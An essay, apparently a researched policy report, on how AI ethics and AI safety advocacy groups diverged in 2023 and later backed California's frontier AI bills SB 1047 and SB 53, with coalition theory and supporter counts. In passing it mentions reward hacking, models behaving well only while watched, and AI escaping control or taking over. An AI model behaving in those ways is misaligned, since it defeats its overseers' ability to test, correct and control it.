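# AI Ethics and AI Safety Groups in US State AI Legislation: Lasting Alliance or Temporary Truce?

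## Who are the AI ethics and AI safety camps, and what divided them?

AI ethics groups and AI safety groups are advocacy organisations that press for AI regulation in the United States. AI ethics groups work chiefly on harm that AI already does: surveillance, discrimination in hiring, lending and policing, and injury to workers, consumers and children. AI safety groups work chiefly on the catastrophes that more advanced AI could cause, including existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2023 leading figures from the two camps attacked each other in public. From 2024 on, organisations from both camps backed some of the same state bills on the most advanced AI models and opposed federal attempts to block state AI laws. Whether that cooperation is a lasting alliance or a truce against common opponents depends partly on how deep the original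 disagreement went.

### Where the two camps come from

The AI ethics camp grew out of research on biased algorithms, critical theory, and science and technology studies. The latter two fields treat a technology as the product of the society that builds it. Roytburg and Miller (2025) explain in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that when a screening tool ranks women's CVs below men's, researchers in this tradition see software repeating an old inequality at scale. They seek remedies mostly outside the code, such as legal accountability for the harm, explanations for the people the system judges, a voice for those people in its design, and regulators with real powers. Typical organisations are the AI Now Institute, which does policy research; the Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded; and the Distributed AI Research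 Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded after Google forced her out as co-leader of its AI ethics team in 2020.

AI safety began with writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that people might lose control of a machine much more capable than themselves. Engineers later turned this worry into a research programme. Its problems include reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task its designers intended, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work is too complex for people to check. Many in the camp came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the interests of future people. The camp favours technical research on alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals people intend), tests for dangerous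 capabilities, outside audits and licensing, and some members want to halt development. Typical organisations are the Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco.

The two camps also have different funders. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. His foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the best-known funder of safety work more broadly.

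Ethics groups rely more on the older liberal foundations. Ten funders, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar, have formed a coalition called Humanity AI and committed $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation. The coalition made its first grants, totaling more than $18 million, in May 2026, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The grants listed in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* include $500,000 for TechEquity, which campaigns to hold technology companies accountable, and $3 million for a project led by the research institute Data & Society. Ethics advocates complained for years that safety groups had more money and better access. Some on the safety side dispute that, and a fund of this size makes the complaint harder to sustain.

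### Groups at the edges

The labels fit researchers better than they fit the organisations that lobby state legislatures. Civil-rights groups draw on decades of antidiscrimination law and treat AI as a new way for employers or landlords to break it. Consumer groups worry about unsafe products, fraud and privacy. Unions bargain over pay, monitoring and replacement by machines, while child-safety groups campaign against sexual deepfakes and chatbots that harm young users. All of these groups work on present harms, which puts them on the ethics side, but they were mostly not part of the academic quarrel. A union can oppose automated firing without having a view on whether talk of extinction is hype. Encode Justice, a youth-led group with nearly 900 members worldwide in 2023, campaigned on both algorithmic bias and catastrophic risk, so it does not belong wholly to either camp.

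Other groups belong to neither camp. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) adds "warriors", who discuss AI in terms of national security and competition with China, sometimes sincerely and sometimes for profit. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) adds accelerationists, who want faster development, as well as open-source programmers, investors and security professionals. It argues that the idea of two camps is a caricature that could become true if people keep repeating it.

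Many individuals hold mixed views, but the division still shows up in who writes papers together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the researchers by the vocabulary of their work and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined people in the same category. About 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The sorting was rough, though, and 51% of researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. The study also covers academic co-authorship, so it offers little evidence about how lobbyists choose allies for a vote.

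### The quarrel of 2023

The two camps were hostile to each other before their public row. In a 2022 Vox article, which the Genetic Literacy Project (2022) republished in part, Kelsey Piper wrote that they "sometimes stridently dislike each other". Late that year the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just started working on safety at OpenAI, compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python.

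In late March 2023 FLI published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The letter also called for shared safety protocols with independent audits, public tracking of large computing facilities, and watermarks on synthetic media. But it drew attention for its questions about extreme risks, including whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization" (reproduced in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

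The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, which it describes as systems that stitch together likely text without understanding it. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had both worked on AI ethics at Google, wrote it with the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. Within days the four published a reply rejecting the letter. They agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds leads the public to trust chatbots' output and to hold the machine responsible. Axbom (2023) quotes their statement that "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices,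 as summarised in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Mitchell said more bluntly in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The Future of Life Institute responded quickly with *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which listed discrimination, misinformation, damage to labour and concentration of economic power as harms that also deserve work, pointed to the institute's support for the European Union's AI Act, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". So on paper the two sides already agreed about a fair amount in the first week, but they could not agree on which danger should take priority.

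The row became personal in May, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google to warn about the technology. When a CNN interviewer asked about Gebru's earlier criticism of the company, Hinton replied that her and her colleagues' concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines outsmarting people and taking over (West Hawaii Today, 2023). Mitchell told Fortune (2023) she was angry that Hinton had not spoken up while he held a powerful position at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. Meredith Whittaker, another critic of the industry, told Fast Company that the earliest and most concrete warnings had mostly come from women, particularly women of colour, and had been easy to ignore. For many on the ethics side, the main grievance was that the safety camp had arrived late and its famous names had drawn the media's attention.

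On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories at release, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics of the statement thought the executives' signatures revealed its real motives. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks in the accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023), but the statement did not mention them.

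### The distraction argument and the safety camp's complaint

One objection, the distraction argument, recurred in all of these exchanges. Its proponents argued that legislators' time, donors' money and journalists' attention are limited. Extinction attracts more coverage than a wrongly refused mortgage, so concern about future catastrophe draws attention and money away from people who are being harmed now. Those people are often poor or from minorities, and the harm to them continues while action is delayed.

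Some critics also see a motive behind the focus on future harm. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, listed wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accused AI companies of using imaginary scenarios to steer regulators away from these harms. Warning that a product might end the world also advertises its power. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the focus on future harm a "rhetorical sleight of hand" that industry figures use to put off accountability.

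Crowding-out and corporate motive are separate claims, and either could be true without the other. Volunteers who had helped to gather signatures for the extinction statement pointed out in TIME that most signatories were academics outside industry. That answers the charge of a corporate plot, but not the weaker and more plausible charge that sincere warnings happen to suit the companies. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who sides with the safety camp, set out the logic of crowding-out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). If the total attention paid to AI's effects on society is fixed, ethics loses whatever safety gains, but if alarm about extinction increases the total, ethics may end up with more. Researchers have since run experiments to test which of these happens.

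Bristow and colleagues trace much of the conflict to a disagreement that no budget could settle, over how likely AI is to escape human control. If the probability is negligible, as most of the ethics camp thought in 2023, any money spent on the risk is wasted. Häggström's case for taking it seriously has three steps. First, it is possible to build machines far better than people at the skills needed to take power. Second, developers could do so fairly soon. Third, unless someone makes sure that the machines' goals match human ones, they may pursue something else at human expense. Anyone who accepts all three steps will think the distraction argument is backwards. Bender and Hanna rejected the idea early, arguing that language models cannot reason at all. Later models have made that claim outdated, but the harms Bender and Hanna listed do not depend on it.

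The safety camp complains that ethics proposals leave the largest dangers untouched. A bias audit can show whether a hiring tool treats men and women differently, but not whether a general-purpose model can help an amateur make a biological weapon or behaves well only while testers are watching. Bristow and colleagues report that safety advocates compare such measures to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Engineers object more narrowly that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be hard to turn into instructions for someone who trains a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument.

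Häggström expected the two camps to be equally eager to silence each other, but found that calls for the other side to leave the debate came overwhelmingly from ethics advocates. Safety researchers rarely objected to work on bias as such, and Hinton said elsewhere that bias and discrimination need urgent attention. Häggström is a partisan, and some people on the safety side were condescending too, dismissing ethics concerns as "pet issues". Still, the asymmetry matters for coalitions, because a safety group could support a discrimination bill without contradicting its beliefs, while an ethics group that endorsed a bill on catastrophic risk had to lend credibility to an idea that some of its own leading voices called a fantasy.

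### Early calls for common ground

Some people tried to reconcile the two camps while the dispute was still new. In 2023, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, wrote on behalf of a working group of researchers from several sectors. In her message, which VentureBeat quoted, she said the group agreed that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention".

Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute went further that October. Their *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) asked Congress for a federal licensing system with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would test for bias, discrimination and manipulation as well as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, and developers would have to show that an advanced system was fair and safe before releasing it. The two groups were trying to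 combine both camps' agendas in one policy, but parts of the ethics camp distrusted licensing. West had already warned, after a Senate hearing that spring, that it could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let companies carry on without facing liability.

By 2024 the appeals had changed in tone, because industry lobbying had grown. A self-described member of the safety community argued in Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy* that the companies' spending dwarfed that of every advocacy group and that a feud among regulation's supporters served Meta and the venture capitalists well. Both camps, the article noted, had supported the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, gave the idea a programme. The two Georgetown University analysts proposed:

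- more AI expertise and better pay in government agencies;
- investment in the science of measuring what AI systems can do and what risks they carry;
- independent audits, under a public body like the one that oversees financial auditors;
- a public system for tracking AI incidents, with powers to investigate;
- compulsory disclosure of matters such as training data, internal test results and risk management;
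- clear rules on who is liable when AI does damage.

Each item was meant to satisfy each camp "for their own reasons", a bargain that required nobody to change their mind about extinction. Bristow and colleagues also hoped for joint institutions, empirical tests of disputed claims, and people willing to say publicly when the other side is right. They reported that some ethics advocates would reconcile only if the safety camp admitted that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies whether or not the risk is real.

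### What states regulate, and how Congress can stop them

The cooperation that followed took place mostly in state capitals. States already regulate many of the areas that AI now affects, such as schools, policing, insurance and housing. They can also act while Congress is deadlocked, and sometimes do so in the hope of forcing it to act. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a count of 107 AI laws passed by 41 states in 2024. Most were narrow, such as the bans in 22 states on AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other sexual images made without consent.

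A frontier bill places duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Legislators usually define these models by the amount of computation used in training, often with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, because computation is a fair proxy for capability and a company can measure it before release. A numerical threshold is also one way to address Mitchell's objection to the pause letter, that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The duties typically include publishing a safety plan, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They are meant to reduce the risk of mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was the first prominent example.

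Bills on algorithmic discrimination apply to systems used to make decisions about people. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covered systems of any size that help to make "consequential" decisions in fields such as housing, employment, health care and education. It required developers and the businesses that use their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it called for impact assessments that check for bias. A lender with a simple scoring program could therefore fall under a discrimination law but not a frontier bill, while a laboratory could have duties under a frontier bill for a model that never judged an applicant.

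In California, an outside group often proposes such a bill to a legislator and campaigns for it. This group is called the sponsoring organisation, and the legislator who introduces the bill is called the author.

Congress can override any of these state laws, a power called preemption, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states require more. Many states, for example, set a minimum wage above the federal one. A federal ceiling bars states from requiring more. Congress set a ceiling for nutrition labels after many states began to consider their own rules in the late 1980s and food manufacturers lobbied for a single standard. States may enforce the strict national rules but not change them.

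Fu and Phillips-Robins note that Congress has usually preempted state laws only when it replaced them with a federal rule. A moratorium, which forbids states to make or enforce AI laws for a set number of years, can block those laws without replacing them. They also find the case for national rules strongest for developing large models, a national industry, and weaker for uses of AI in areas such as housing and insurance, where states have the experience. A preemption law based on that distinction would override the frontier bills that safety groups value most and spare the discrimination laws that matter most to ethics groups, while a blanket moratorium would block both.

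## What would separate a lasting alliance from a temporary one?

A tactical coalition holds together only because its members share an opponent or support the same bill. A lasting coalition continues after the opponent or bill is gone, and each side makes sacrifices for the other's aims. The two look alike during a fight, since both produce joint letters and witnesses on the same side of a hearing. If a federal law blocked frontier AI bills but spared discrimination laws, safety groups would have a reason to fight it and ethics groups would have a reason to stay out, so a tactical coalition would probably break up.

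### Shared beliefs and shared bills

The best-known account of why political alliances hold is the advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) defines an advocacy coalition as a group of actors that share "policy core beliefs" and coordinate their behaviour more than trivially.

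*The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination* (Kammerer and Ingold, 2025) describes the framework's three layers of belief. Deep core beliefs are general convictions about how a society should work, such as how far the state should intervene, and they apply to every topic. Policy core beliefs apply those convictions to one field, and include views on how serious a problem is and how, broadly, government should approach it. Secondary beliefs concern how to carry out policy, including particular measures, monitoring and funding. In AI policy, a general distrust of corporate power would be a deep core belief. The view that discrimination is a more serious problem than loss of control would be a policy core belief, and a preference for one reporting deadline over another would be a secondary belief.

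Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected organisations to change secondary beliefs fairly readily and policy core beliefs hardly at all. An alliance that shares only secondary beliefs therefore depends on the beliefs its members are most likely to change. For example, a safety group and a civil-rights group might both want developers to report serious incidents to a state agency. If the safety group later concludes that federal licensing would prevent catastrophes better, it can stop supporting the state requirement without changing its policy core beliefs, and the civil-rights group would lose its partner. Satoh, Gronow and colleagues (2025), in *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies*, write that "coalitions of convenience" between members with different beliefs and goals are "likely to be short-lived", but this is a passing remark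 that they did not test.

Fear can hold such an alliance together for a while. Sabatier and his colleagues called the tendency to exaggerate an opponent's power and malice the "devil shift." Weible and Nohrstedt explain that it leads coalition members to overestimate both the threat and the harm of doing nothing, which gives them a reason to put up with each other.

It is less clear which beliefs make up the policy core of AI regulation. The ethics and safety camps are two coalitions that sometimes want the same bill if the core question is which harm should take priority, but one coalition with internal disagreements if it is whether governments should bind AI companies by law at all. In climate policy, Satoh and colleagues treat as core whatever beliefs actually divide the participants. They point out that nuclear power can be just another policy instrument in some countries and a matter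 of principle in others. By that rule, the core of AI policy could change with the agenda. Both camps agree that states should be allowed to regulate AI, but they could split over how a new regulator should spend its budget.

Recent evidence also suggests that shared secondary beliefs are a stronger basis for cooperation than the theory implies. Kammerer and Ingold studied Swiss climate policy at three points between 2004 and 2022. They measured cooperation through surveys that asked organisations whom they worked with, and beliefs through submissions to government consultations. Agreement on secondary matters predicted later cooperation about as well as agreement on the policy core. Cooperation also brought policy core beliefs closer over time, but only indirectly, through partners who already shared beliefs. The direct effect of working together was statistically indistinguishable from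 zero.

Switzerland is a favourable setting for such a study because its political system pushes opponents to bargain. Satoh and colleagues compared climate policy in nine countries and found that organisations keep more to like-minded partners where institutions let a majority govern alone. The United States, with its strong federalism, doesn't fit neatly into either type. The Swiss result is a reason to look for converging beliefs among American AI groups, but only weak evidence that their beliefs will converge.

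The age of a policy field matters too. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) studied three new issues in Switzerland: fracking in one canton, food waste, and antibiotic resistance. Organisations that agreed on policy core beliefs often disagreed about measures, and cooperation was often as dense across groups as within them. In the fracking case, six left-wing and green organisations differed from the other sixteen on core beliefs, but on measures they were part of a bloc of eighteen that favoured restrictions. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that a shared opponent can bring organisations together in a new field, where beliefs are still unsettled.

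AI regulation was a new field in 2024, and an alliance between groups with different core beliefs is roughly what one would expect at the start. That it formed is therefore weak evidence about whether it will last. Weible and Nohrstedt recommend watching a field for ten years or more, and the cooperation on state AI bills is less than three years old.

### One event or a long campaign

Research on social movements pays more attention to how organisations run an alliance. In *Coalitions of Contention*, Levi and Murphy (2006) examined successful and failed attempts to build coalitions for the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. They distinguish enduring coalitions from "event coalitions", which form around one protest. The Seattle protests brought together trade unionists, environmentalists and direct-action protesters, and Dissent's *Not Your Parents' Protest* (2000)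 describes their mutual support as rarely seen before or since.

Common interests and a common way of presenting the issue turned out to be necessary for a coalition but not sufficient. Somebody also has to keep managing conflicts among the members. A shared dislike of unregulated AI companies can explain why a coalition of AI ethics and AI safety groups is possible, but not who settles the argument when a legislator offers to save the bill by cutting one partner's favourite clause.

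Tarrow (2005), in *The New Transnational Activism*, sorts coalitions by how deeply their members are involved and how long they last. Event coalitions and campaign coalitions both involve members intensely, but campaign coalitions last longer. Their members can pursue one issue from venue to venue without merging or agreeing on much else. Public Welfare Foundation (2025), in a review of research on how coalitions form, likewise reports that loosely affiliated ones may need less shared belief. The two AI camps could in principle work together on frontier bills for a decade and still disagree about extinction risk.

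### Agreement on the measure without agreement on the reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein took a more hopeful view of cooperation between people who disagree. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) defines an incompletely theorized agreement as one in which people agree on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it, but need not agree on fundamental principle. When an abstraction divides them, they look for agreement on particulars. Two judges might both rule for a tenant, one out of concern for the poor and the other out of respect for contracts, and write an opinion that mentions only the lease. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) also describes the opposite case, where people agree on an abstraction such as equality under the law but disagree about much else.

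Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy two years before the public row. They thought it suited disputes that are unlikely to be settled soon but involve an urgent, shared practical problem. They worried that legislators who see a field quarrel will start to treat it as a collection of interest groups. They blamed a polarised debate in the early 2000s for a missed chance to shape nanotechnology policy. They cited a more successful precedent in the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, whose consensus on concrete goals helped prepare the 1972 arms control treaty.

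Stix and Maas suggested several areas where the camps could agree, including norms for publishing research that others might misuse, military AI, disinformation, and limits on opaque systems that manipulate people. On manipulation, one advocate might fear commercial surveillance and another might fear a regime using the technology to entrench its values indefinitely, but both could support the same regulation. Their examples, which they did not mean to be complete, did not include frontier AI bills or laws on hiring software. They also accepted that some projects would matter to only one camp.

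The main objection to such agreements is that they can hide a conflict that returns later. Stix and Maas concede that partners who skip the underlying dispute may not know where their agreement ends, so it can break down suddenly. For example, a law might require developers to report "serious incidents", and a few years later a regulator might have to decide whether the term covers a model that wrongly rejected thousands of benefit claims. The safety group might want a short list of catastrophes, to keep the regulator focused, while the ethics group thought it had won a general duty to report harm. A quick deal can also cut short a conversation that might have led both sides to prefer a different policy.

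Stix and Maas reply that partners can limit the danger by tying their agreement to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests, instead of a slogan about responsible AI. They accept that the agreement is a stopgap and that deeper debate should follow, but argue that waiting for that debate to finish could mean missing the period when policy is still open to influence. This is a good defence of making the deal, but it doesn't show that the deal will last, and careful drafting settles only the conflicts that the drafters foresee.

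### Five tests

The research suggests looking for five signs of a lasting alliance in the record: the groups work together on multiple bills, reciprocate support, share an organisation or staff, refuse separate deals, and stay together after their opponent is gone. Reciprocity, refusing a separate deal and outlasting the opponent deserve more weight because they are harder to explain as convenience. A tactical coalition could also work together on several bills and share an office if its opponent stayed around long enough.

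Repetition means that the same organisations from both camps appear together again in another year or another state. It is stronger evidence if they do so after a defeat. If each bill drew different groups, that would count against a lasting alliance. The overlap between lists of signatories gives a rough measure, but signing a letter that someone else wrote can take five minutes, and some names may recur only because organisers contacted the same groups each time. A group's absence can also mislead, since one that works only in California has no reason to lobby in New York, so the fair comparison is among groups active in both states.

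Reciprocity means that each camp supports bills that matter mainly to the other. A safety group could show it by lobbying hard for a law on biased hiring software, or a civil-rights group by spending scarce time on a bill about biological weapons. If each camp joins only bills that already contain something for itself, their interests merely overlap. Supporting the other camp's bills is harder for ethics groups, because some of their allies ridicule talk of extinction. An ethics group's support is therefore stronger evidence of commitment, and a safety group has less excuse for staying silent.

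The best excuse for a group's silence on its ally's issues is division of labour. A safety group with two lobbyists may leave hiring law to civil-rights lawyers who know it better, and the lawyers may prefer it that way. The advocacy coalition framework also predicts that leaders of cause groups have less freedom in the positions they take than leaders of groups with material interests. A cause group may therefore be unable to exchange favours as a trade association can. One check on these excuses is what else the group works on. A safety group's silence on discrimination means little unless it also lobbies on other issues outside frontier policy, such as child safety and copyright.

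Weible and Nohrstedt distinguish weak coordination, in which organisations exchange information or adjust their behaviour towards shared goals, from strong coordination, in which they make plans together and carry them out. Shared organisation, such as a joint steering committee, a coordinator whom both camps pay, or an agreed rule for deciding which amendments to accept, would be evidence of strong coordination. Contact only through the legislator's office would be evidence against it. But a committee may exist because one funder paid for it and close when the grant ends, and people change jobs for reasons unrelated to strategy. Having little formal structure does not prove that an alliance is weak either, because small groups may have nobody to spare for a committee, and much cooperation happens in phone calls that leave no public record.

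The clearest test of the alliance is how each camp responds when offered what it wants at the other's expense. Congress could enact strong frontier safety rules and in return bar states from passing discrimination laws, or it could take over frontier regulation and leave discrimination to the states. A group that turns down a good offer like this sacrifices some of its own aims for the alliance. If it accepts, or goes quiet while its partner protests, it has put its own aims first.

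A safety group's refusal is weak evidence of loyalty unless the offer is good. The group may refuse because the federal rules are weak or because it expects the bill to fail. Acceptance is ambiguous too, because a group that thinks a catastrophe could happen within a few years may take binding rules now and sincerely regret what its partners lose. It helps to know what reasons the group gave at the time and whether it tried to protect its partners' laws in the negotiations.

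Whether the alliance survives after its opponent is gone is the test closest to the definition of a lasting alliance. It is also the hardest to apply, because the AI industry is not about to stop lobbying. Partial versions of the test may arise when companies drop their opposition to a particular bill, or when a fight over preemption goes quiet for some months. If the two camps start something new together during such a lull, that is evidence of a lasting alliance, while a return to the arguments of 2023 would be strong evidence against one. A fall in joint activity is harder to interpret, since it could mean only that the legislative session has ended or that a small staff has moved on to another urgent issue. Continued cooperation is also ambiguous, because groups that expect the opponent to return have good reason to keep working with their allies.

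## Who backed California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53?

AI ethics and AI safety groups have worked together on two frontier AI bills in California, both by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Far more AI ethics groups supported SB 53 than SB 1047, but SB 53 also required much less of AI companies.

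### SB 1047 and its three sponsors

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reports that, before training a model, the final version required developers to be able to shut it down completely and to write a safety and security protocol. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and from 2026 they would have needed an independent audit every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 1047* (2024), critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack or autonomous crime that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat offence.

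The bill also protected whistleblowers and began planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of *SB 1047* illustrated the need by citing the Washington Post, which reported that Meta was aiming to buy 350,000 specialised AI chips while Stanford's natural language processing group had 68.

Three organisations sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the group behind the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk. Economic Security California Action campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against concentrated corporate power, which puts it on the ethics side. The third sponsor, Encode Justice, belonged partly to both the safety and ethics sides.

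In their letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the sponsors gave very different reasons for supporting the bill. The Center for AI Safety quoted its extinction statement and warned that the next generation of models might have new and dangerous capabilities. Economic Security wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models and could give better deals to favoured competitors. It praised clauses then in the bill that required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish their prices and treat customers equally. When the bill reached Newsom, Teri Olle, Economic Security's director, called for holding Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power" in a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

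Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, openly acknowledged that supporters had different motives. He told KQED that they did not have to find "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible, because hackers and hostile states could use the same models to attack infrastructure or design biological weapons. The partners, each with its own clause to defend, had what Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measure without agreeing on the reasons.

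The two camps' interests overlapped in one place, CalCompute. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group, urged Wiener to limit private donations to CalCompute because the likely donors were the companies that the bill would regulate. This worry about corporate capture is common among ethics groups, and the institute raised it about the part of the bill furthest from its own mission.

### Where the ethics groups stood in 2024

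The Assembly committee listed 39 supporters of SB 1047 in June 2024. Twenty were companies or investors, most of them small, and 13 were AI safety groups. Apart from Encode, only four advocacy groups came from outside AI safety: Economic Security, the grassroots network Indivisible, the California branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), and the Latino Community Foundation, which was the closest thing on the list to a civil-rights group. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, which both defend civil liberties online, registered as "support if amended". Later supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, which both urged Newsom to sign the bill that September.

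The best-known critics of the safety camp, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR, do not appear on either side of the June list, and neither does the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). National research institutes seldom register positions on state bills, so their absence means little. The ACLU lobbies regularly in Sacramento, so its absence is more significant, but civil-rights groups also had another bill to work on that session. AB 2930 would have required users of automated decision tools to assess them for discrimination. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the Assembly committee that strengthened SB 1047 by making outside audits compulsory.

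No ethics group was on the list of opponents either. All 21 were businesses or trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and an association of companies that supply road barriers. OpenAI, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also had lobbyists working against the bill, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune also reported that eight members of Congress asked for a veto and that Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Sunny Gandhi of Encode told Fortune that he had not expected a counter-offensive on that scale.

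Some of the opponents' arguments could have appealed to the ethics camp. The Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 1047 regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses. Discrimination laws also regulate uses. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, from a free-market think tank and its allies, claimed that the bill would phase out open-source AI near the frontier, and it cited the progressive Center for American Progress as a supporter of open source. Newsom repeated the argument about uses in his veto message, objecting that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. An ethics group could have made the same objection in 2023, but there is no sign that the argument drew any of them into opposition.

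### How SB 53 took shape

The partnership continued after the veto. Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025, and Encode and Economic Security, which had both sponsored SB 1047, sponsored it too. Secure AI Project, a newer safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the safety camp's sponsor. Calvin, a lawyer, had by then moved from the fund to Encode, which was between the safety and ethics camps.

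The first version of SB 53 contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of *SB 53*. These were the two parts of SB 1047 that people outside the safety camp could most easily support. Oakland Privacy, which had asked for changes to SB 1047 in 2024, now supported the new bill outright, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in May.

Newsom had meanwhile appointed a working group of academics to study frontier models. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection under the slogan "trust but verify". Wiener added those ideas to SB 53 on 9 July, days after the US Senate had rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In a press release from Encode AI (2025) that mentioned the moratorium's defeat, Olle welcomed the change and called CalCompute a "public option for cloud computing".

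SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in that it doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or make anyone build a shutdown switch. This made it much easier for the sponsors to win support for the bill. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which matched the report of the governor's own experts. The number of registered opponents, including those that asked for amendments, fell from 21 for SB 1047 to nine for SB 53.

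### Who supported SB 53

Two official analyses from September 2025 list supporters of SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) has 56 entries but only 54 organisations, because Encode appears three times under different names. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) has 48 entries. A third list comes from a letter to Newsom dated 24 September, which Encode AI published. The table sorts each list by the organisations' main work.

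| Type of supporter | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, Assembly list | SB 53, Senate list | Letter to Newsom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups | 13 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Encode | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Children, parents and young people | 0 | 13 | 5 | 16 |
| Privacy and technology accountability | 0 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Labour, economic justice and community | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Companies and investors | 20 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
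| Universities and others | 1 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
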